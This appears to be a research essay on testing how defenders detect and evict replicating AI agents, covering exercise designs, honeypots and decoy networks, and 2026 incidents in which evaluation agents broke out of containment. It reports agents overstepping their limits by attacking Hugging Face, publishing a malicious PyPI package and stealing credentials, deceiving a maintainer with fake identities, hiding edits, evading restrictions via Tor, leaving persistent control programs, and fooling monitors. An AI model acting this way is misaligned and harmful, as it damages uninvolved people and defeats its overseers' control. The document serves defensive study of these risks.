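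The agent will keep running after the defenders go home. A team that works eight hours a day covers only 40 of the 104 hours between Monday at 9 a.m. and Friday at 5 p.m. If attempts succeed 33% of the time and targets are plentiful, one copy missed in the evening becomes 50 in about nine hours. The researchers could freeze the network overnight, but this would remove one of the agent's main advantages. Keeping one defender on call each night would be more realistic.

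The referees inspect the machines from outside and record the following measures.

| Measure | What the referees record |
|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the start of the first copy until a defender begins investigating a real trace of the agent |
| Time to eviction | Time from detection until the last copy stops, provided that none returns |
| Copies missed | Copies still running when the team declares the network clean |
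| Copies that return | New copies on machines that the team had already cleaned, and how they got there |
| Staff hours | Time that each defender spends on the agent |
| Outage | Hours during which staff or customers can't use a service |

In a hypothetical run, the first copy starts on Monday at 9 a.m., and an analyst notices an unexpectedly busy GPU at 2 p.m. The team removes 14 copies and declares the network clean on Tuesday at 11 a.m., but it has missed a copy on a backup server. By Wednesday morning, four of the cleaned machines have copies again. The team removes the last one on Thursday at 4 p.m., and none appears over the weekend. Eviction took 74 hours from detection, but a test that stopped when the team declared the network clean would have recorded 21.

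### What to compare the results with

Each team should also spend a week defending against human attackers who have the same starting machine and goal as the agent. The human attackers have to install the same model, because otherwise they would have much less to hide. This comparison shows whether the agent is harder to evict than the intruders that security teams already face.

Runs of the same agent without defenders show how far it would have spread if no one had tried to stop it, and they are easy to repeat. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs with four models, all of which made their first attempt to exploit the target after about 30 seconds. A human team can't repeat a week-long exercise under the same conditions, because its members remember the first one.

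With six teams, three could face the agent first and three the human attackers first. The researchers would rebuild the network between the two weeks, with new passwords and different security holes. Varying the order balances out learning if a week against the agent teaches a team as much as a week against people. If it doesn't, the researchers can compare only the first weeks, which loses half their data.

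Comparing each team with itself also removes much of the effect of differences in skill. The human attackers' effort is harder to control. At the regional round, the red team's leader could ask for more or less pressure on particular student teams. Anthropic reports that Claude came 10th of 28 teams in an earlier competition of this kind in 2025, but that the attackers had targeted it less aggressively than the human teams. In a research exercise, the attackers should get a fixed reward for every hour they survive, whichever team they face.

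Six teams of eight people working two 40-hour weeks would use 3,840 staff hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the defenders alone would cost $384,000, not counting night work. The ECB expects firms to do a TIBER-EU test only about once every three years because of the cost and staff time.

Even at that price, the results would leave a lot of uncertainty. If all six teams evicted the agent, its true survival rate could still be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. The comparison with human attackers could be more informative. If both were equally hard to evict, the agent would outlast the humans against all six teams only about 1.6% of the time. It would outlast them against at least five teams about 11% of the time, so winning five of the six comparisons would be weak evidence of a difference.

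### Who would respond

In the worked design, the defenders control every machine on the network. Outside a laboratory, copies might be spread across rented servers and several companies' computers, and no single organisation could remove them all. The model's developer could block only the copies that use its service. A cloud provider could quickly switch off its own servers but no others. A national computer emergency team could warn thousands of organisations but might have to rely on them to act. The police could seize machines, but probably not fast enough to keep up with an agent that copies itself every few hours.

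Gruetzemacher (2026) writes that very little work covers how to contain an AI system that is already outside human control, and proposes a framework for doing so. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers set escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

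So far, most exercises have been discussions. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* explored how US companies would share information and respond to an AI security incident. In IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants played US government departments facing a possible loss of control at an AI company.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as in the scenario.

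*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a similar game in Washington, in which the players took a few months to properly shut down an AI system internationally. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that they had lost. Games like these can expose disagreements about who should act, but whether the copies survive depends on the scenario and the players' judgement.

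A live exercise could measure how much time responders lose to coordination. Separate teams would play the developer, the cloud provider, the emergency team and the police, each with only the powers its real counterpart has. If the cloud provider took eight hours to act on a report, that delay would far exceed the 2.3 hours that defenders have on average when 33% of attempts succeed.

### Testing METR's judgement

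If an agent starts running without permission inside an AI company, the company is the obvious first responder. METR considered this case in an assessment published in May 2026, after studying internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. It judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them robust to a high-priority shutdown effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation.

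METR's expert assessment, based on model tests, public evidence and information from the companies, found that agents were considerably weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at software work that is easy to check. A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR thought that the most capable models at the time would find it very hard to evade monitors in the same way, because they relied on written reasoning, which monitors can read, for difficult tasks.

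The pilot gave the public limited assurance. Companies could redact their non-public information from the report, and could withdraw without explanation until they had approved any of it for inclusion. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

An exercise could test the judgement more directly. With a company's permission, a small control team would let an agent try to set up and hide a harmless deployment in an isolated part of the company's computing cluster. At first, the security staff would not know about it. After a week, the control team would tell them that an unauthorised deployment might exist, which would start the active investigation. A few days later, the team would confirm that the deployment existed and order a high-priority shutdown. Every copy would have an expiry date and a kill switch that the agent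 couldn't reach.

If the deployment survived the shutdown effort, METR's conclusion would no longer hold for that agent and company. If the staff removed every copy within a day, that would support the conclusion, though another company's staff might be slower. The original assessment is nine months old, and METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026, which would be a good opportunity to add such an exercise.

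## Honeypots and decoy networks

An exercise with human teams can only test an agent that the researchers already have. A honeypot can run for months at little cost and record agents that others have released. Several teams have put decoys on the real internet for this purpose. A tester could also build a fake internet of decoy hosts, accounts and payment services and release an agent inside it, but no published test appears to have done this with a replicating agent.

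### Waiting for agents on the real internet

The best-known project comes from Palisade, which also produced Air and colleagues' study. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes decoy servers at ten internet addresses, running a vulnerable version of the remote-login software SSH. Reworr and Volkov gave the servers sensitive-sounding domain names and listed them on search engines popular with hackers.

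Nearly all the visitors to such a server are ordinary bots, scripts that try the same passwords and commands everywhere. To find agents among them, Reworr and Volkov used prompt injection, planting text that a language model may take as an instruction. One planted message described a secret command that required the name of the first US president. A script would ignore this, but a language model or a person might answer, so Reworr and Volkov also measured the delay. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. They needed both tests because most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents.

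In about three months, the servers logged 8,130,731 contacts, and Reworr and Volkov judged eight of them to be possible AI agents. The project's website, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later listed 16,629,593 contacts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones, with December 2025 as the last month shown. That is less than one potential agent per million contacts. A contact counted as a potential agent if it responded to the planted text, and as a confirmed one if it also replied quickly enough. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, and three of those addresses produced ten detections, so there may have been very few separate attackers.

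Some of the potential agents were probably people. One early visitor followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which Reworr and Volkov thought was more typical of a human. In the later figures, 11 of the 14 failed the timing test, but a slow agent would fail it too, so these could be people or agents. In *Hunting for AI Hackers*, Reworr acknowledges that the method could produce false positives and miss advanced agents, and plans to measure its accuracy. With totals this small, a few mistakes in either direction would change the results considerably.

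The method has probably become worse at catching agents since then. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that prompt injection was generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. An agent that ignores the planted text is counted as an ordinary bot.

Their replacement is a decoy service that requires information in return for something useful to the agent. A fake deployment service might require a written change record before it hands over a password, and models differ in how they write such records. Pasquini and colleagues combined these differences with the model names that agents gave when a service prompted for one, and identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. With separate probes, they identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. A defender could use these methods to check whether intruders on two machines run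 the same model and harness, as copies of one agent usually would.

However, those experiments included only AI agents, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the decoys distinguish agents from bots, which is the harder problem on the live internet. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary contact in 100,000, it would produce about 166 false positives among 16.6 million contacts, compared with the 14 potential agents that Palisade counted.

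### What a count of zero would show

If Palisade's servers had flagged no agents, that would be decent evidence that few agents break into weakly protected servers at random and obey instructions they find there. It would be much weaker evidence about agents in general. There are about 3.7 billion public IPv4 addresses, and the decoys occupied ten. If 1,000 agents each probed 100 random addresses an hour for three months, there would be a 56% chance that none of them reached a decoy. Listing the decoys on search engines makes contact more likely, but only for agents that use those search engines.

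Agents may also ignore servers of this kind. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 in the records of a public web-security service that may have come from AI agents. Agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access, and three times they tried to hack public data providers. A decoy set up to record password guesses would probably have recorded none of this.

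A count above zero wouldn't establish replication either. Palisade's decoys only imitate a server, so no copy could have run on them. To detect replication, a decoy would have to let a copy start and record its attempts to spread, without letting it reach anyone else's machines. That would raise questions of consent and liability. The researchers would also need to show that the visitor was a copy, for example by tracing it to a machine whose owner had never installed it.

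A decoy is more likely to attract a replicating agent if it offers something the agent needs. An agent that copies only its harness needs a model to call, so it might look for model servers that their owners have left open. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reports on a malicious agent that searched for exposed models and recruited other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four decoys that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running models. Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, the decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. The number of addresses doesn't measure the number of agents, and many of these visitors may have been ordinary bots looking for free computing power.

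### Building a false internet

A tester can release an agent inside a closed network that imitates the internet, instead of waiting for one to reach a honeypot. The network would contain simulated companies to break into, cloud providers that rent out servers, and services that accept payment, all running on the tester's own machines. The agent could replicate for weeks without affecting anyone else's computer. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good argument for this isolation.

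Each step of replication needs its own imitation.

| Step | What the tester has to build | What is hard to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Find a machine | Addresses, domain names, a search engine and many different hosts | The size of the internet, where most machines have no easy way in |
| Rent a server | A cloud provider with sign-up, billing and machines that really start | Fraud checks and GPU shortages |
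| Pay and prove identity | Payment, email and phone services, with identity checks | Staff who review suspicious applications |
| Break in | Real software with real security holes | People who use, patch and watch the machines |
| Copy the files | Enough storage, realistic transfer speeds and a local library of models | Other heavy traffic that could hide a transfer |
| Start the copy | Real GPUs, or a model service with revocable keys | The variety of hardware and software |
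| Keep running | Bills, restarts, expiring passwords and active defenders | Slow and inconsistent responses from many organisations |

Some of these parts already exist. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) automatically generates test environments with no internet access. Their mock services start with data and return random errors on 25% of calls. It grades agents from the services' records, so an agent gets no credit for an action it only described. A replication test could likewise count a transfer only if it appears in the payment service's ledger.

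Language models can also simulate much of a decoy network. *Honeyval* (2026) used them to generate the replies of fake web services. The hacking agents could report a decoy and leave, but the fake services largely fooled them and kept most of them engaged for longer than rule-based decoys did. A tester could use the same method to fill a simulated internet with plausible websites. But an agent can't run a copy of itself on a simulated website, so any machine it might move to has to be a working one.

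A false internet is expensive because it needs working machines. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between simulated networks, which are fast but represent machines only abstractly, and emulated networks, which run real operating systems. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) estimates that repeating one set of its experiments on an emulated company with 10,000 machines would cost $50,594 in cloud computing. That estimate gives each machine 5 gigabytes of disk space, less than a twentieth of what the larger Qwen model's weights need, so a test of full replication would cost considerably more.

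Isolation also depends on which model the agent uses. An agent that runs on a commercial model must connect to the company that hosts it, which leaves one real route out of the false internet. In the hacking study *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) allowed one attacking agent to connect only to its model service, logged its other attempts to get out and checked the containment before each set of runs. An agent that runs on its own copy of the model weights doesn't need this connection, so it is a safer choice for a first test.

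A tester can use an imitation internet to learn which of two agents spreads faster under the same conditions, or which defence slows them more. But even a convincing imitation would poorly predict how far an agent would spread on the real internet, because the tester decides how many hosts have security holes and how many have GPUs, and those choices largely determine the reproduction number.

### Decoys as a defence against AI attackers

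A defender inside the test can use decoys too. The experiments on this so far concern hacking and defence, not replication.

In an early study from 2024, cited by Frydman and colleagues, researchers used Caldera, an attack-automation tool from the US non-profit MITRE, to test deception against AI-based attackers. The attackers were planning programs that chose from a fixed list of actions. Across 72 trial attacks, deceptive files made more of those actions fail. This is weak evidence about language models, which can invent new actions.

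Singer and colleagues tested a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the attacker. It stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 30 runs with them. The drop could be partly chance, since the model rarely succeeded even without decoys. It spent about 90% of its commands on decoys, which is better evidence that they worked.

Their tests with scripted attackers show the limits of decoys more clearly. On a network modelled on the 2017 Equifax breach, one attacker still achieved 86% of its goals against a set of decoys. That share fell to 3% when the defender added detailed monitoring of who touched the decoys. Decoys mostly just delayed attackers unless defenders used them to find and remove intruders, which often stopped the attack. One set of decoys delayed an ordinary attacker by 49% but delayed an attacker that already knew the network by only 2.5%. Later copies of a replicating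 agent could inherit what earlier copies had learned, so decoys might work less well against them.

Roh and colleagues went further by moving attackers away from the real target. Before the attack, an AI defender read a web application's source code and planned fake pages and passwords for it. Once a visitor touched one of these, or attacked a place the defender had predicted, a router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. One of the attackers was ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026. The table gives the number of tasks on which the attacker compromised the real application.

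| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Decoys and isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

These effects are large, but each task was run only once per setting, and nine of ARTEX's 40 defended tasks had no valid run. ARTEX had won 30 of the remaining tasks without a defence, and its true success rate on those 30 with the defence in place could still be as high as 11.6%.

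ARTEX's attacks succeeded against the isolated copy rather than the real application on 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in less than half a minute. Another system, AgentTrap, put decoys beside a real target that stayed reachable, and the attackers' success rate fell only from 95.8% to 79.2%. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks were different. Roh and colleagues didn't test whether blocking the same visitors would have protected the application equally well.

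Moving an agent into a decoy network instead of blocking it lets researchers watch what it does as it continues. A replication test could count the agent's copies there. The router would need more work first, because it handled one attacker at a time and copies on several machines would each arrive as a new visitor.

### When an agent suspects a test

All of these designs assume that the agent treats the decoys as real, or at least that its suspicions don't matter. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* gave good reason to doubt this. AISI put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the full name of the employee running it, reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research and worked out that it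 was in an evaluation. AISI tried to block these leaks after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information.

The agent was told to investigate, so the result is evidence that it can find clues about its environment, but not that it would look for them without being told to. However, a replicating agent has to explore its surroundings to find other machines, and could come across similar clues along the way. AISI adds that removing as much detail as possible may not help, because an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test.

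An agent's instructions strongly affect how often it recognises decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt covered honeypots, and 19% when it didn't. A test with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with another.

Evaluation awareness can raise or lower the measured replication rate. An agent that believes the network is fake may refuse to attack it, or deliberately do badly. It may also act more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which may be why calling the task a safety test helped Air and colleagues persuade a Qwen model. Suppose an agent would replicate in 40% of real opportunities but suspects a test in half of its runs. If it never tries when suspicious, the measured rate is 20%. If it always succeeds when suspicious, the measured rate is 70%. A tester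 who doesn't know what the agent believed can't tell whether to correct the figure up or down.

An agent recognizing that a network is fake is a bigger problem for measuring propensity than capability. In a capability test, researchers can tell the agent that the network is fake and ask for its best effort. If it then replicates, it can do so under those conditions, although it might not attack real machines. If it fails, it may still have held back.

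Researchers can also ask agents after an attack whether they suspected a honeypot, as Pasquini and colleagues did when developing their decoys. But an agent's statements about decoys can be inconsistent with how it treats them. In Roh and colleagues' study, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those 30 it identified another item as a decoy in the same report. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

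A more practical approach is to keep suspicion as similar as possible across the runs being compared. Roh and colleagues told every attacker to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, including those that faced no decoys. A replication test could use the same false internet and prompt with and without defenders. If suspicion distorted both replication rates by similar amounts, the difference between them would still give a fair estimate of the defenders' effect. Each run should also start with an empty memory. ARTEX kept its records between tasks, and in 147 of 176 runs its tools returned material from other tasks.

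Agents can doubt that a target is real even when it is, so using real targets doesn't solve the problem. In a test where agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, AISI found that the agents had mixed beliefs about whether the targets were real.

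## Agents on the live internet

AISI's evaluation was a live-internet trial because its agents were connected to the open internet and so could act against real people. A live-internet trial is controlled if the researchers decide beforehand which systems the agent may touch, record what it does to them and can stop it at any moment. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which a replicating agent faced real defenders. The nearest evidence comes from hacking evaluations by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI that in 2026 reached outsiders who had not consented.

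### Who owns the machines

How much a live trial can show about defenders depends on whose machines the agent can reach. Palisade's researchers rented and set up every target in their chain of copies from Canada to India. The files crossed the real internet, but the only outside defenders were the hosting companies, which can suspend a customer's server if they see signs of abuse. Testers can add their own blue team, but the trial would then be much like a cyber range with slower connections.

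Outside firms can also agree to take part, as banks do under the TIBER-EU testing framework without warning their security staff. However, a firm can consent only for itself. A replicating agent might find a supplier's password on the firm's servers and copy itself to the supplier, which has not consented.

Researchers should avoid running a live trial without consent, but they can cause one by mistake. Containment failed in the OpenAI and Anthropic evaluations, while AISI had deliberately allowed internet access but didn't expect its agents to use it against people. All three organisations had told their agents to solve hacking challenges and none had told them to replicate, so the results concern hacking and defence rather than replication.

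### A weekend inside Hugging Face

Published timelines of the attack on Hugging Face give different start dates, mainly because they include different activity. Fortune (2026) puts the start on July 9. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 02:28 UTC that day to 14:14 UTC on July 13. That four-and-a-half-day period includes the agents' preparations on a third party's machine. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11 to 13, which is the better period for judging Hugging Face's defenders.

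| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | No break-in yet | Agents reach the internet and find Hugging Face users' login credentials |
| 11 (Saturday) | Agents run their first commands on production servers | The evaluation continues |
| 12 | Agents have administrator-level access to several clusters | Many of the agents' runs end |
| 13 | Staff cut off the agents, whose last recorded action is at 14:14 UTC | The evaluation continues |
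| 16 | The company discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | |
| 17 | | Staff ask, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | | An alert points to unexpected behaviour by agents inside OpenAI |
| 20 | Staff confirm that they have already revoked some of the credentials OpenAI found | Staff link their agents to the attack and block the evaluation |
| 21 | | The company discloses its role |

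*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's inquiry to July 16, but OpenAI's own report gives July 17.

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, which suggests Monday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's technical report, the agents took full control of a server at 19:53 UTC on Saturday, and their last action came after the security team cut network access. They were therefore inside for at least 42 hours, and for about 62 if they got in at the start of Saturday.

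Forty-two hours is much faster than the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations, but it would still be slow against a replicating agent. An agent that tried to copy itself every 45 minutes would make 56 attempts in that time. If an average of at least one attempt succeeded, the population could sustain itself. This estimate is based on a single weekend.

The defenders had evidence of the attack before Monday. According to noze, several layers of monitoring produced signals, but nobody escalated or connected them in time. The agents weren't especially careful either. Fortune reports that Hugging Face found most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed. Failed attempts help defenders only if they lead to the agents' removal, and here the agents remained for most of two days. Some of the failures happened on machines that Hugging Face couldn't monitor, so it could have acted on only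 some of them.

### Cleaning up after the agents

To evict an intruder, defenders have to know which passwords and keys it has stolen. The agents had encoded much of their data, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face's staff had to work out the encoding to find the rest. Replacing only the secrets found in the first search would have left most of the stolen ones working. Hugging Face also began replacing other secrets as a precaution against undetected thefts.

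Hugging Face's staff used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They started with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack code. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines. An exercise that gives its blue team an AI assistant without such safeguards may therefore overstate how quickly an unprepared company would respond.

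The agents could also have watched the defenders' response. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation by Swarm traces, reports that the agents had access to Hugging Face's internal Slack and searched it for information about their evaluation. Few cyber ranges include the defenders' own chat, where a real team might well discuss an eviction.

Some traces remained for months after the eviction. In September, the outside investigators decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had left on a public link-shortening service. Hugging Face recognised the contents and had already revoked the credentials in them, but it hadn't known about this list of links. The code is much less useful to an intruder without working credentials, though it could still save a later agent some effort.

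### Why the attack faded

Activity in the attack on Hugging Face had halved before the defenders cut anything off, so they do not deserve all the credit for ending it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a replay of the incident, contains 17,613 actions. According to noze's daily figures, 7,677 of them took place on July 11 and 3,892 on July 12.

The reason probably lies at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records there for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the runs ended early on July 12, and the investigators don't know why. Two batches of agents that had started at different times stopped at about the same point.

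Nobody can rerun a real incident without its defenders to see whether the agents' activity would have faded anyway. The records support the narrower conclusion that the agents were still active on Monday and stopped when Hugging Face cut their access.

### A week to find the source

Hugging Face had removed the agents from its network but couldn't stop the evaluation they came from. OpenAI kept running that evaluation for another week, apparently without knowing that it had anything to do with Hugging Face.

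The two companies made the connection by comparing stolen credentials. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident. It had also found one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation, but what it knew on its own wasn't enough to get the agents stopped at their source.

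This delay is hard to reproduce on a cyber range, where the referees know who is running the agent. It also postponed common-cause removal, which only OpenAI could carry out. If the agents had been trying to return to Hugging Face, they would have had seven days to do it.

OpenAI's own security staff had earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to the same hacking evaluation, ExploitGym, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after a service failed under heavy use, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the methods they had found. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were on the public internet a day later.

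OpenAI took 23 days after the June alert to block the evaluation, even though it owned the computers and could have stopped the agents at any time. It had misjudged what it was seeing. Judging OpenAI by that delay is a little harsh, because the June and July agents came from different runs and the early signs looked less serious at the time, but OpenAI acknowledges that some of those signs could have led to an earlier response.

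Once OpenAI treated the matter as urgent, it moved quickly. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents were using to pass messages. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models behind most of the attack. They had missed one version with little traffic, which they found and shut down on July 29. OpenAI's staff had started that version themselves, so it wasn't a replica, but a security team could just as easily miss a quiet replica and declare the network clean.

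These events only weakly support METR's earlier judgement that such agents couldn't withstand a high-priority shutdown, because OpenAI had started these agents deliberately and they were trying to pass a test, not to keep running.

### Anthropic's victims did not notice

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude models broke into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

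Anthropic started the review on July 23, identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. The two it had reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third. A later passage in the same post implies that none of the three had noticed, but Anthropic had confirmed this for only two. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before the notices went out.

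Two organisations are too few to estimate how often victims would notice an attack like this. Even if the two had been chosen at random, the share that would notice could be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. They also weren't a random sample, since Claude got in with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and organisations with weak passwords may well have weak monitoring too.

In the most serious incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped on its own after concluding that the company was real. A researcher who saw only the company's side of the attack might have credited its defences with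 ending it.

The remaining incident is the only one of the three in which a defender outside Anthropic is known to have acted. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware. The model stole the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to get into more of the company's systems.

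An hour is a fast response by the standards of most security teams, and it probably prevented many more downloads. But removing the package from PyPI didn't recover the stolen credentials or clean the 15 systems. A replicating agent could spread quickly through a central library like this, but the library's operators could also block further copies with one action. The owners of infected machines would still have to remove the existing copies.

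In this run, the model also faced ordinary obstacles that simulated networks often leave out. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number, all of which failed, then found a free email provider that didn't ask for one. An agent trying to rent servers might face stricter checks, and this single success is little evidence that it would pass them.

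### The maintainer who refused

Agents at AISI reached real people during a hacking challenge that was run 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

The difference between the models is less certain than it looks from those figures. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and one agent's decision could raise the count in several of them.

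In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It studied the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

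These people had no warning and no reason to think they were part of a test, which makes their caution more convincing than the same behaviour in an exercise. They also couldn't evict the agent. The maintainer could protect the project but couldn't see where the agent was running or switch it off, and the agent could have moved on to a less careful project. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

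AISI's own monitoring led to the shutdown. On the morning of July 28, it flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Staff began investigating within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

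Detection took up to three days and removal took an hour. Removal could hardly have been faster, because AISI controlled every machine the agents ran on. A company that found the same agent on somebody else's servers would need much longer. The detection time is probably more typical, because AISI relied on general security monitoring instead of a system built to watch the evaluation. Detection would have taken longer if the agent hadn't used such a conspicuous tool.

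### Did the model think it was real?

If the agents attacked outsiders only because they thought the targets were simulated, the incidents are weak evidence of what agents would do when they know a target is real. Anthropic leans towards this explanation for its own incidents. It had told Claude in the prompts that there was no internet access, and Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real.

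AISI's October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, makes the explanation less convincing for that incident. AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation they believed was real.

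For a live trial, this means that clearer instructions about which targets are real won't reliably keep an agent away from outsiders.

### Persistence without replicas

None of the published accounts describes an agent that copied its weights or its harness to an outsider's machine. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its incidents. But some of what the agents built persisted, and some of it spread.

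The clearest case is at Hugging Face, where the agents ran code on 41 production servers. According to OpenAI, they installed a small control program that checked for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. noze describes a group of these programs, installed on eleven machines, that restarted by themselves. The program couldn't make decisions and depended on commands from the agents, which were still running at OpenAI. To a defender, this still looks like replication, because the same unwanted program keeps appearing on new machines.

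Schneier on Security asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. One technical difference is that OpenAI could disable the whole attack by stopping its own evaluation. The Morris worm carried everything it needed to spread, so shutting down the machine it came from did not stop the copies already running elsewhere.

Access also remained usable after the agents that obtained it had stopped. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model came across secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator control of an internal service. At AISI, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them. In both cases, new agents continued from where earlier ones had stopped, but no agent had copied itself.

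A defended replication test could check whether an evicted agent left behind anything that would help another agent get in. A day after the eviction, researchers could start a fresh agent on a machine outside the cleaned network, tell it nothing about the earlier run, and see whether it gets in faster than the first one did. If it does, the defenders have missed something that helped it.

### From incidents to measurements

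The 2026 incidents show how people behaved when they didn't know an AI agent was coming, which no cyber range has shown. Some staff saw an alert and decided it could wait, and two companies took a week to find out that they were investigating the same attack. Estimates of removal time that leave out such delays will probably be too short.

However, researchers can't calculate a removal rate from these incidents without knowing how many defended networks the agents tried to enter and how each one responded. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs, most of which presumably never touched an outsider's system. The 9,000 scanned targets are closer to the count researchers need, but nobody has reported how many of them the model seriously attacked or how many had anyone monitoring them. Organisations that blocked an agent at the first attempt may never find out that the intruder was an AI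 agent.

The incidents also have no baseline for comparison. Hugging Face might have taken just as long, or much longer, to evict a skilled human team over the same weekend. None of the agents had been told to replicate or survive, so they had little reason to hide copies, save resources for later or avoid detection. An agent with those aims might have lasted longer, although installing and running copies would also have given the defenders more to find.

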